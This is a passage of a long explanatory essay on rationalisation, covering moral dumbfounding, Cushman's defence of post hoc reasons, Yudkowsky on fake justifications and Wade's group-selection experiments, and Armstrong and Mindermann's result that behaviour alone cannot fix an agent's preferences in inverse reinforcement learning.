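The psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew a stronger conclusion from interviews in which people ran out of reasons. In a study from 2000 that circulated widely but never appeared in a journal, he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both. Many dropped one reason after another but kept their verdict, and finally admitted that they could not explain it.

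Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. In 2001 he used it to support his social intuitionist model, in which quick intuitions produce most moral judgements and reasoning usually comes afterwards, largely to persuade other people. If a person keeps her verdict after giving up every reason she offered for it, those reasons probably did not produce it.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many participants did not believe the story's assurances and still thought the siblings were likely to come to harm. Others condemned incest whether or not it did any harm. Once the researchers excluded everyone who had either of these reasons, almost no participants counted as dumbfounded.

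Readers can reasonably doubt a story's assurance that an affair between siblings did no damage. Someone who knows something about families may judge the act by how such affairs usually turn out. When the interviewer rejects her reason, she may stop defending it out of politeness but still believe it. On this view, the interviewers unfairly dismissed reasons that people continued to hold.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason after someone else has supplied it is weak evidence of having relied on it. They checked whether people could state the principle unprompted and whether they applied it elsewhere. For example, someone who says that siblings should not risk harming each other might be expected to object to boxing. Many participants who endorsed a principle failed one of these tests. When McHugh and colleagues excluded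 only people who passed both, they again found some who appeared dumbfounded.

These tests may themselves be too strict. People follow rules of grammar that they cannot state, and a moral rule could guide someone's verdicts in the same way. Even a clear case of dumbfounding would show only that the reasons a person gave were not the ones that led to her verdict. The police chief study is better evidence, because Uhlmann and Cohen knew what they had changed, whereas Haidt's interviewers had to guess the cause of a verdict from what students said.

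### From a group to a single person

When experimenters assign a hidden factor at random and the groups then state different principles, the factor must have caused the difference, apart from chance. It is harder to show that the factor changed people's judgements first and that the judgements then changed their principles. For example, reading Push first might strengthen a philosopher's conviction that killing is always wrong, which might then lead her to condemn Switch. Her principle would then have produced her judgement of Switch, even though the order of the cases had influenced the principle. To tell these possibilities apart, experimenters would have to control when people settle on a principle, as Uhlmann and Cohen did when they had evaluators commit to criteria first.

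There is also some evidence that people's principles and judgements are related in the way they suppose. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) found that people's judgements of moral dilemmas varied with how far they agreed with rules against doing harm. Their judgements also depended on whether the dilemma drew attention to the rules or to the consequences, and on whether the person tended to think intuitively or deliberately. The correlation with rules cannot show whether the rules or the judgements came first, but it would be surprising if the rules had no influence.

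These experiments don't measure how often principles follow judgements in ordinary life. The experimenters chose dilemmas in which two respectable principles conflict, and jobs for which several kinds of merit are plausible, because a hidden preference can make a difference in those situations. They could have got the same results even if principles settled 95 of every 100 decisions people make and most of the other five involved conflicts like these.

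It is even harder to tell whether one particular person's principle produced her judgement. Giving her a matching case with the other victim is an unreliable test, because the students who read about both Tyrone and Chip almost always stuck to their first answer in the second case. A liberal who accepts the sacrifice of Chip, and then of Tyrone, looks like a committed consequentialist, but she might have rejected both sacrifices if she had read about Tyrone first.

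## Can it be rational to invent reasons afterwards?

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that inventing reasons after acting is often useful, though psychologists usually treat such reasons as mistakes. He notes that much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than reasoning. These tend to guide people fairly well because natural selection, past rewards and the experience of earlier generations have shaped them. Someone who asks which beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible may therefore learn something true, even if she didn't have them when she acted.

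### Learning from a flinch

In one of Cushman's examples, a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. Ordinary reasoning goes from beliefs and desires to an action. She goes the other way, from the action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here a is the action, d her desires and b her beliefs, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that a rational person with those beliefs and desires would act that way. The second is how plausible those beliefs and desires were to begin with. Without it, she could just as easily conclude that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her jumping back as well as venom does. Once she adopts the belief that snakes are dangerous, she can reason from it. Her instinct only made her jump back, but the belief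 also gives her a reason to keep a child away from the woodpile.

Cushman calls this a useful fiction. It is a fiction because the belief she arrives at did not cause the recoil, and some invented figures illustrate how it can be useful. Suppose she is 30 per cent confident that snakes are dangerous, and assumes that a person who thought so would recoil 90 per cent of the time and a person who thought them harmless 10 per cent. Her own recoil then raises her confidence to 79 per cent. Now suppose she knew that the recoil was instinctive, and that people instinctively recoil from 60 per cent of dangerous kinds of animal and 10 per cent of harmless ones. She would end up at 72 per cent, so the false explanation of her recoil leads her to nearly the same conclusion about snakes as the true one.

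It does so only because the instinct is a guide to danger. Imagine a manager who feels uneasy about an applicant with a foreign accent, and who would feel equally uneasy whether or not he was reliable. Her unease is not evidence about his reliability, so if she began 30 per cent confident that he was unreliable, she should stay there. If she treats her unease as though she had good grounds for it, she would reach 79 per cent by the same arithmetic.

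Cushman expects a person who jumps away from a rubber snake to blame a misfiring instinct and learn nothing from it. He also grants that rationalisation would do harm if people acted only from sound reasoning or from error. A man who wants biscuits from the kitchen but wanders into the living room would then conclude that he never wanted biscuits. But to discount a misfire, a person has to work out where the impulse came from, and rationalisation gives the wrong answer. Cushman's theory is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why people rationalise than as a reason to trust the reasons they invent.

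How often rationalisation helps is an open question. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that any benefit depends on the subject matter, and that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right on average. His main real-life example is also disputed. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Cushman says that most mothers just follow the custom, and that a mother who rationalised it would correctly conclude that the food is dangerous. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point out that most of the mothers interviewed already believed this. The interviews don't show whether the mothers avoided the food because of this belief or had acquired the belief in the way Cushman describes.

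Inventing a reason afterwards can also change what people want. Cushman describes a tennis player who rushes to the net after serving, out of habit. When asked why, she says she wanted to catch her opponent off balance. That wasn't why she did it, but she may then adopt it as an aim and plan other shots around it, which would make her explanation true of later points.

The experimental evidence for such changes is thin. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one holiday destination over another they had rated equally. People then rated the supposed choice higher, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman replies that the experimenters had assigned the choice at random, so people had nothing to learn from it. That is fair, but it means such experiments cannot confirm his theory either.

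### The pejorative sense

In another commentary on Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that he has left out the kind of rationalisation people usually complain about. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices, tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, recalls that he recently sold her a damp one, and keeps the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

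Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, the manuscript of a chapter published in 2017, define this sense precisely. A person favours a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest. The same factor then biases her search for a justification, and the justification she accepts doesn't mention it. They offer two tests:

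- If the reasons she gives had not been available, she would have been about as confident anyway.
- If she had not preferred the conclusion, she would not have found those reasons good enough.

Dana appears to fit both descriptions. Neither test is conclusive, because a biased person may still give up when she can't find a plausible excuse, and may sometimes find an argument that would have convinced anyone.

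This definition is narrower than the one used so far, which counts any reason found for a conclusion reached in some other way as a rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think it is often fine to look for reasons after reaching a conclusion. A reader who hears that ice-cream manufacturers have found that ice cream prolongs life can reasonably assume that the study is flawed and then look for the flaw. The woman who recoils from the snake may not be rationalising either. If her recoil is decent evidence of danger, it supports the conclusion it led her to favour. Their disagreement with Cushman is largely about how many real cases resemble the snake and how many resemble the $20.

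In cases like the $20, the main problem with inventing reasons afterwards is that criticism of those reasons doesn't address the real motive. If a friend proves to Dana that last week's paper was dry, she will look for another excuse, because the damp paper was never why she kept the money. She can't examine her own motives properly either, since she is examining the wrong ones. The mistake can also spread to her judgements of other people. Dana later sees a man called Julio keep extra change in a café and reasons that, since she did nothing wrong, neither did he. That inference adds no new bias, but it relies on a premise she rationalised.

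Dana also finds her excuses before she walks away. If she had found none, she might have handed the money back. Her excuses may therefore have helped cause the act, as the changed criteria probably helped cause the choice of police chief, but they still leave out the $19 she stood to gain.

In his reply to the commentaries, Cushman accepts the distinction and separates self-serving rationalisation, which generally makes reasoning worse, from self-benefitting rationalisation, which generally improves it. He leaves open whether one mental process does both. As evidence for the better kind, he cites work on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Some people see at once that the ball costs 5 cents, and only then work out why, by adding 5 cents and $1.05 to get $1.10. They find this reason afterwards, but unlike anything Dana did, it also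 tests the answer. Someone who first said 10 cents would get a total of $1.20 and have to think again.

### Being held to one's reasons

An invented reason may also do some good later. Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, argues that rationalising lets people work out which reasons are good ones to act on, because they come under practical pressure to be consistent. He adds that rationalising prompts them to establish meaningful patterns in what they do.

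Suppose a teacher gives a student an extra week for an essay because the student is charming, but sincerely explains that she did it because the student's mother is ill. A month later, a student she finds tiresome, whose mother is also ill, asks for the same thing. The teacher must grant the extension, find a relevant difference or admit that illness was not the reason. If she grants it because of the reason she invented for her first decision, she treats the tiresome student better than she otherwise would have. Or she might realise that half the class has some family trouble and that she can't run a course this way, and so learn that her reason was a bad one.

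Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, also commenting on Cushman, argue that giving a reason commits a person to acting on it in future, and that her reputation suffers if she doesn't. This would explain why people stick to reasons that played no part in their original choice.

The pressure has limits. The teacher may find a relevant difference too easily, as people do when they decide that whichever qualification the male applicant has is the one that matters. Consistency can also keep a person committed to a bad reason, such as Dana's belief that everyone keeps the wrong change. Summers does not defend the reasons as accurate accounts of why people acted. In a blog post about his paper, Summers (2016) warns readers not to trust him when he tells them why he has acted.

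### Arguing in a group

Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people. That would explain why people look mostly for arguments on their own side. Each person can rely on opponents to find the opposing arguments, provided that people judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

The card puzzle with E, K, 4 and 7 gives this some support. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that only 9 per cent of students solved it alone, while 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. If each student had a 9 per cent chance, about 43 per cent of groups of six would contain someone who could solve it alone, so discussion seems to have helped some groups find an answer that no member would have found alone. But the 9 per cent comes from only 32 students. If the true rate was 20 per cent, which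 is closer to other results, 74 per cent of such groups would contain a solver. Even then, the solver had to convince the others, most of whom had probably begun with a wrong answer, and they had to recognise the better argument.

A group will do less well if everyone in it favours the same policy, because it will hear only one side. Its members must disagree, and the dissenters must feel free to speak. Someone with a say in the outcome must also care more about finding the right answer than about winning. This doesn't have to be one of the advocates, since a jury can reach a good verdict even if neither lawyer changes their mind.

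Finally, the group has to be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. That is easy with the cards, because anyone can check the solution once someone explains it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt a similar defence of philosophers, that a profession benefits from stubborn advocates of unpopular views. The quality of an argument is hard to judge in moral philosophy, and philosophers' biases may lean the same way instead of cancelling out. If nearly all philosophers are well off, for instance, they may all be too quick to accept an argument that the well off owe little to the poor.

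Altay and Mercier point out that having to give reasons can also change the choice. In a study they cite, having to justify their decisions made people in Hong Kong pick a compromise option more often and people in the United States pick it less often. Each group moved towards what its own culture approves of. If someone chooses an option because she can defend it, her reason did affect her choice, but the choice may be better evidence of her wish for approval than of how much she values the option.

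### Fitting principles to judgements

Moral philosophers often look for principles after making their judgements, and do so openly. In reflective equilibrium, a method named by John Rawls, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they agree.

Peter Singer's argument about famine shows how the adjustment can go in either direction. Most people judge that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. This judgement fits the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. But the principle also implies that well-off people should give away a great deal of money to save distant strangers, which many of them had considered optional. A person can respond by rejecting or qualifying the principle,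 or by changing her mind about the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite people whom Singer convinced as probable examples of reasoning that is not rationalisation, since few of them can have wanted to be convinced.

This differs from fake justification in two ways. First, the person is prepared to give up a judgement if it conflicts with a principle that fits her other judgements well, whereas the friend with the jewelled laptop was never going to return it. Second, she doesn't claim that she reached her judgements through the principle. She may be telling the truth when she says, "I thought at once that I should save the child, and this principle explains why better than any other I know." If she said instead that she had derived her duty to the child from the principle, she would be misreporting how she came to believe in that duty, even if the principle were correct.

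One can still reasonably ask why the judgements deserve any weight. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in a blog post, mention that people's intuitive ethical judgements may be more trustworthy than their reasoning. Cushman suggests that intuitions contain the lessons of evolution, culture and experience, and that reasoning alone cannot improve its goals. But he means improvement in biological fitness, and he leaves it to philosophers to say whether that is the kind they want. Suspicion of outsiders may have helped people's ancestors survive without being any guide to how one should treat outsiders. Judgements may also depend on accidents such as the order in which a person considered the cases, and a principle fitted to those judgements will then contain the same error.

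It is also not enough for a person to say that she would revise her judgements. If she has compared fifty of them with her principles over the years and changed the principle every time, she is probably defending her judgements.

Any of these defences could apply to the friend with the laptop. After saying that the purchase was meant to help people who have no laptops, the friend might come to care about them, feel bound by the statement, or be held to it by critics, and so might spend the next million on 5,000 cheap laptops. Helping the poor would then be the true reason for the second purchase but still not for the first, and the jewels would remain better evidence of what the friend valued at the time of the first purchase.

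## Can any goal be made to justify any policy?

We can easily show that the jewelled laptop is a poor way to help people without laptops, but most policies are harder to check. In *Fake Optimization Criteria*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could prove that Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, would resign if he cared only about the good of his country. A critic might say that a new president would rescue the economy, and Mugabe might answer that the country would collapse without him. Both argue from the same goal, and both can find some support for their case.

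Yudkowsky thinks people are good at arguing from practically any goal to practically any action. His extreme example is an inquisitor arguing that God's infinite love for his children requires burning some of them at the stake. But if people can do this easily, the critic's argument that Mugabe should resign is also weak evidence of what the good of Zimbabwe requires.

Yudkowsky suggests that this knack evolved because someone who could persuade the tribe to kill his rival for the common good was more likely to leave descendants than the rival was. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), he adds that people argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe, and so evolved to believe such arguments themselves. A reader, Michael Vassar, asked for evidence and pointed out that most people detect lies only about as well as chance. If listeners can't tell a sincere speaker from a liar, sincerity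 gives little advantage, though people may still have the knack even if it didn't evolve this way.

Yudkowsky mentions one way to detect the distortion without knowing the right answer. People's opinions about office politics tend to match their own interests, though they deny any connection. Suppose ten department heads each argue that the company would gain most by giving its one new post to their department. At most one of them is right, so at least nine are wrong. To tell which ones are wrong, we would need to know where the post would actually help the company most.

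### A criterion with no motives behind it

Yudkowsky therefore looked for a process that optimises for a single known criterion, so that he could compare its results with what people had expected. He chose natural selection, which optimises for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Natural selection has no compassion, politics or taste to distort the outcome. If biologists expect it to produce something humane and it doesn't, their own values probably influenced the prediction.

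The biologists he meant were group selectionists such as the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued in 1962 that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. On this view, populations that breed without restraint exhaust their food and die out, while restrained populations survive.

But unrestrained animals have more offspring than their restrained neighbours. Suppose restrained animals leave two surviving offspring each, unrestrained ones leave three, and the offspring take after their parents. If one animal in ten is unrestrained at the start, more than 85 per cent are unrestrained after ten generations. Restraint can survive only if unrestrained groups die out, and restrained groups replace them, faster than unrestrained animals spread within each group.

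Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, list the conditions in which this kind of group selection works best. Groups must be small, contain close relatives, seldom exchange members and leave no survivors when they fail. These conditions seem so rare that most biologists think it is an unlikely cause of cooperation, although the debate continues.

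Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, shows why it matters whether the group members are related. A trait that costs an animal c offspring and gives its neighbours b extra offspring can spread if

rb > c

where r measures how closely the neighbours are related to the animal. If restraint costs one offspring and saves enough food for the neighbours to raise three more, r must be above one third. Full siblings have an r of one half, so restraint can spread among them. It can't spread among first cousins, whose r is one eighth.

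### What Wade's beetles did

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that the biologist Michael Wade created extreme conditions in the laboratory that seemed not to occur in nature. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), Wade describes selecting among whole populations of red flour beetles every 37 days by their number of adults, favouring large populations in one treatment and small ones in another. He also kept control populations in which selection acted only among individual beetles.

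The populations changed substantially within a few generations, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). To find out how, Wade measured nine traits, including how many eggs the beetles laid, how fast they developed and how readily they ate eggs and larvae.

Yudkowsky says that Wynne-Edwards expected selection for small populations to produce voluntary restraint and enough food for everyone. Yudkowsky reports that the laboratory result was cannibalism, with adults adapting to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae".

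The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes that claim in *Deep atheism and AI risk* but could not find the result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. He reports in a footnote that adults in the populations selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as those selected for large size. He found nothing about female larvae.

However, Carlsmith's figures are averages over all the small populations, which differed a good deal from one another. Wade found the averages surprising because the small populations did as well as the controls, or better, on every trait that should help a population grow, yet contained far fewer adults. When he looked at each population separately, he found significant differences among them in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs.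 He concluded that there are many ways for a population to stay small.

The average can mislead. Suppose the control beetles eat six eggs each in a test, and beetles from four small populations eat ten, four, four and four. The small populations average only 5.5, even though one of them is much more cannibalistic than the controls.

Yudkowsky is right that group selection for small numbers can produce cannibalism, but wrong to present this as the result of the experiment. Some beetles even laid fewer eggs, which resembles the restraint he says the group selectionists naively expected, though it may only mean that those beetles were in poor health. The 1976 paper doesn't support the detail about female larvae. Carlsmith acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind, and Wade did publish more on these experiments in 1977 and 1979.

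Cannibalism was also less surprising than Yudkowsky's telling suggests, because flour beetles eat their young anyway. The entomologists Flinn and Campbell call it a very important influence on the species' numbers. In their experiment, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven and adult males two. *Physiological bases of genetic differences in cannibalism behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) describes strains of a related beetle that kept their different rates of cannibalism for more than twenty years without selection to maintain them. Cannibalism can therefore be hereditary, and a biologist who knew the beetles might well have thought of it as one way for a population to stay small.

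One reader objected that humans short of resources have often thought of cruel solutions. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that the group selectionists had not thought of this one. Another reader complained that he was predicting the failure of their theory after the fact. That complaint is partly fair, because Wynne-Edwards was writing about wild animals 14 years before Wade's paper, and Wade selected for low numbers of adults rather than for enough food for all.

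Natural selection is also an imperfect way to find out what a criterion recommends because, as Yudkowsky grants, it can't maximise fitness. It works only with existing variation, so it can show that a policy satisfies a criterion reasonably well, but not that it is the best possible one. Wade applied one criterion to many populations and got several different answers. His results still count against the view that restraint was the only way to keep populations down.

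### What group selection can do

Experiments on hens are a better example of a criterion that favours an unexpected policy. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, compared a natural way to get more eggs, breeding from the hens that lay the most, with breeding from all the hens in the most productive cages. According to Prosocial World, egg production fell when he chose the best layer in each cage, because those hens did well partly by attacking their cage mates. When he chose whole cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations. Indiana University reports that deaths from aggressive pecking fell from 68 per cent to under 9 per cent.

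The breeder wrongly assumes that the best individual layers will make the best flock. But group selection also produced the peaceful result that a sentimental observer might have hoped for, so we can't conclude from the beetles that its results are always ugly.

Prosocial World points out that the hens in each cage were siblings under both methods, so kinship alone can't explain the difference. But kinship does affect how well such selection works. Muir and colleagues bred quail for weight, keeping 16 birds to a cage. When the birds in a cage were half-siblings, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13 grams when they came from different families. Deaths were also lower among the half-siblings, at 6.6 per cent versus 8.5 per cent.

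Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade, reviewed the laboratory experiments in the 1990s and concluded that group selection had been effective in all of them. Later results have been more mixed. When researchers selected insect-killing worms for the number that emerged from each host, only one of three experiments showed a significant response. In 2026 Wade and other researchers published a review of 280 studies that documented selection at more than one level, such as individuals and groups. They acknowledge that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished. They also included only studies with direct evidence of the effect, so the total doesn't show how often researchers looked for it and failed to find it.

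These experiments show that group selection can work, but not that wild animals restrain their breeding. An experimenter who decides which groups reproduce creates a condition that sceptics think is rare in nature. Prosocial World replies that groups in the laboratory form much as they might in nature, but the sceptics also doubt that whole groups die out often enough. Yudkowsky accepts that group selection was later revived in a different mathematical form. Goodnight (2005) argues in *Multilevel selection* that Hamilton's rule combines group selection, individual selection and heredity, so the two sides are partly describing the same process in different terms.

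People don't value genetic fitness above love or fairness, so one can ask how mistakes about it bear on human morality. Yudkowsky answers that people who misjudge what one simple criterion favours will do worse with many values at once. But group selectionists misjudged a criterion in a difficult science, and people may be better at judging what helps their own children.

When a reader asked how anyone could overcome such a universal bias, Yudkowsky replied that bridges nevertheless stay up. An engineer can calculate whether a design will carry 40 tonnes, and arguing well for the design won't strengthen a beam that is too thin. People have the most room to argue about a policy when they can neither calculate its effects nor try it out, as with Mugabe's resignation.

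### Three agents that behave alike

Someone trying to learn what an agent values has to infer the goal from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any goal is compatible with any policy here too, even if the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves and how the world works. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from her behaviour, usually so that it can pursue them for her.

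Their proof uses three terms:

- A policy, π, specifies which action the agent takes in every situation it could face. This is more complete than a policy in the everyday sense.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. It represents what the agent values.
- A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. It contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes.

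The observer sees the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, we can choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour. Applied to the friend who bought the jewelled laptop, they look like this:

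| Agent | How it chooses | Reward for buying the jewelled laptop | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Minimiser | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent agent | Buys the laptop whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three agents buy the laptop. The maximiser gets what it wants, the minimiser does the one thing it wants to avoid, and the indifferent agent wants nothing. Asking about their motives would not tell them apart, because answering is also an action. One can give the maximiser a reward of 1 for talking about jobs whenever someone asks, and adjust the other two to match. Watching them in new situations would not help either, because the policy already covers every situation.

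The difference matters to a helper, who should hand the maximiser the laptop and keep it away from the minimiser, but doesn't need to do either for the indifferent agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Suppose the helper must choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the agent and the other worth −1, without knowing which is which. A wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin yields 0 on average, which still loses 1, half the maximum loss.

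Yudkowsky's question about Mugabe is different because it assumes a competent planner. He asks what such an agent would do if it pursued the good of Zimbabwe, and that question has an answer even if nobody can find it. Similarly, a competent agent who knew the prices and wanted as many people as possible to have laptops would not buy the jewelled one, though an incompetent agent with the same goal might. So a charge of fake justification depends partly on a judgement about how well the accused reasons.

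### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Occam's razor, which advises choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour, does not rule out the minimiser. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something, and they find that the three odd pairs are among the simplest available.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. In any pair that fits her behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, the pair must be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise the pair and the instruction would together make a shorter program for the policy. A few instructions are enough to build each of the three odd pairs from the policy. If those also take 100 bits, each odd pair is at most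 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair.

A reasonable pair matches human judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann think such a pair is longer than the odd ones, because it must specify her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must record how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also settle questions on which people disagree, such as which answers to certain gambling puzzles are rational. If all this adds 50,000 bits, a preference for simplicity will overwhelmingly favour the odd pairs.

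This part is a conjecture rather than a theorem, and there is a good objection to it. Describing someone's values and habits of thought may be the shortest way to describe their behaviour, just as it is shorter to say that a chess player is trying to win than to list a move for every position. The reasonable pair of values and habits might then be as short as any other.

It would be hard to use simplicity to distinguish an explanation of an agent's behaviour from its reverse. Reversing every reward and having the planner aim for the lowest leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the description by only a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this difference as negligible. That is open to question, because a standard way of favouring simple explanations halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a 20-bit advantage makes an explanation about a million times as probable.

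But such an advantage may come from the programming language rather than from the person. Someone could design a language that writes the reasonable pair, or its reverse, as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short to write, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Without an independent reason to prefer one language, an advantage of a few bits is a poor reason to believe that someone wants to live rather than die.

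### Assumptions that help

The observer therefore has to assume something about the planner or the reward function that the person's behaviour can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions and compare the problem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but usually choose what they value more. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an action a is proportional to the exponential of its value:

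P(a) ∝ exp(value of a)

If someone offered tea or coffee chooses tea 88 per cent of the time, she chooses it about 7.4 times as often as coffee. An observer who assumes that the odds of choosing tea are the exponential of the difference in value infers that she values tea about 2 units more, because exp(2) is about 7.4. This assumption rules out the minimiser, who would choose the drink she values less, and the indifferent agent, whose choices would not depend on her values.

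Treating people's mistakes as random noise works badly when they make the same mistake repeatedly. A man who wants to be in bed by eleven but watches television until two every night will seem to value television more than sleep. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer a person's preferences and biases together. A more flexible method, from about the same time as the theorem, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first attempt.

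The observer could also ask the man which of his actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's answers depend on their culture, the order of the questions and how the issue is framed, much as the order of the boxcar cases affected philosophers. Treating his answer as evidence is still better than ignoring it, but it requires assuming that he is usually right about himself.

People make such assumptions all the time. If a man gives his sister the wrong medicine, most people suppose that he misread the label, not that he wanted to harm her and had been pretending to love her for years. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree on such judgements, and infer that they share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. That agreement makes the assumptions usable but doesn't prove them, since people could share a mistake.

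To accuse the friend with the laptop of fake justification, we have to assume that the friend can divide a million by 200 and would act on the answer if helping the poor came first. This is a modest assumption about an adult with a million dollars to spend. We can infer much less about Mugabe's motives by assuming he was competent, because even a capable president who cared only about Zimbabwe could have been wrong about what would happen after he left.

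## Can everything an agent values be derived from one principle?

Many different goals fit the same behaviour, so anyone who wants to know what a person values has to assume something about her. Yudkowsky thinks nearly everyone ultimately values more than one thing. He therefore rejects, for nearly everyone, the tempting assumption that a person values everything else as a means to a single end, such as her own advantage or happiness, so that all her other values follow from one principle and facts about the world. He also thinks people who believe this of themselves often reveal other values in the way they defend it.

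### The egoist and the believer

In *Fake Selfishness*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he was purely selfish and that Yudkowsky should be too. Yudkowsky asked why a selfish man would want this, when he could more easily exploit an altruist. The man answered that selfish people realise it is in their interest to do productive work instead of passing laws that infringe on his property. Yudkowsky replied that he already opposed such laws and, as an altruist, had chosen a job he expected to benefit many people, including this man, over one that paid more. He then asked whether the man had started from his own interests and found that converting people served them best, or had wanted to convert people and then looked for a selfish reason. The man admitted it might be the second.

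Some invented figures show how weak his reason was. Suppose a law would cost him $10,000, and one more vote against it has a one in ten million chance of stopping it. Winning one person's vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to him, far less than he could earn in the time it takes to win the argument.

Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century German philosopher of egoism, had a better answer. He said he wrote because he wanted his thoughts to exist in the world, and that he would publish them even if they deprived his readers of peace. He didn't invent a benefit to himself. But wanting one's ideas to spread is different from wanting wealth or safety, and calling both selfish doesn't derive one from the other.

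*Fake Morality*, also on Read the Sequences, discusses believers who fear that without God's rewards and punishments, nothing would stop people from murdering each other. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that a powerful being has credibly threatened to kill her if she enters a bathroom between seven and ten in the morning. If it withdrew the threat, she would be relieved, and wouldn't worry about what would now keep her out of the bathroom. So someone who is horrified that God might not punish murder must already have something against murder. Yudkowsky adds that believers don't ask what would stop people from eating pork if there were no hell. If punishment were the only thing wrong with murder and with eating pork, losing it should trouble them equally in both cases.

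The believer may just be afraid that someone will murder her, whereas her neighbour eating pork does her no harm. That fear would explain the difference without any moral objection to murder, though her wish to stay alive would still be a value she hadn't derived from God's commands. One could distinguish the two explanations by asking whether she also dreads what she herself might do.

Religious thinkers have drawn the same distinction. A passage in the Talmud lists bloodshed among the things that the law would have had to forbid even if scripture had not, and pork among the prohibitions that seem to have no reason. Many theologians would also say that God's will makes murder wrong, which is different from saying that only the fear of hell prevents it. People wanted water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. In the same way, they could hate murder for its own sake even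 if its wrongness depended on God. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works against a claim about what motivates people, but not against the theological claim about what makes murder wrong.

### A machine that wants complexity

*Fake Utility Functions* describes an opponent who wants a superintelligence to maximise complexity and expects it to encourage a mother's love for her children because the relationship is complex.

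Even if the relationship is complex, that only shows that the machine would give it some value. To predict what the machine would do, we have to compare a family with everything else the machine could make from the same matter and energy. If a family scores 5 for complexity and another use of the same resources scores 50, the machine would choose the other use.

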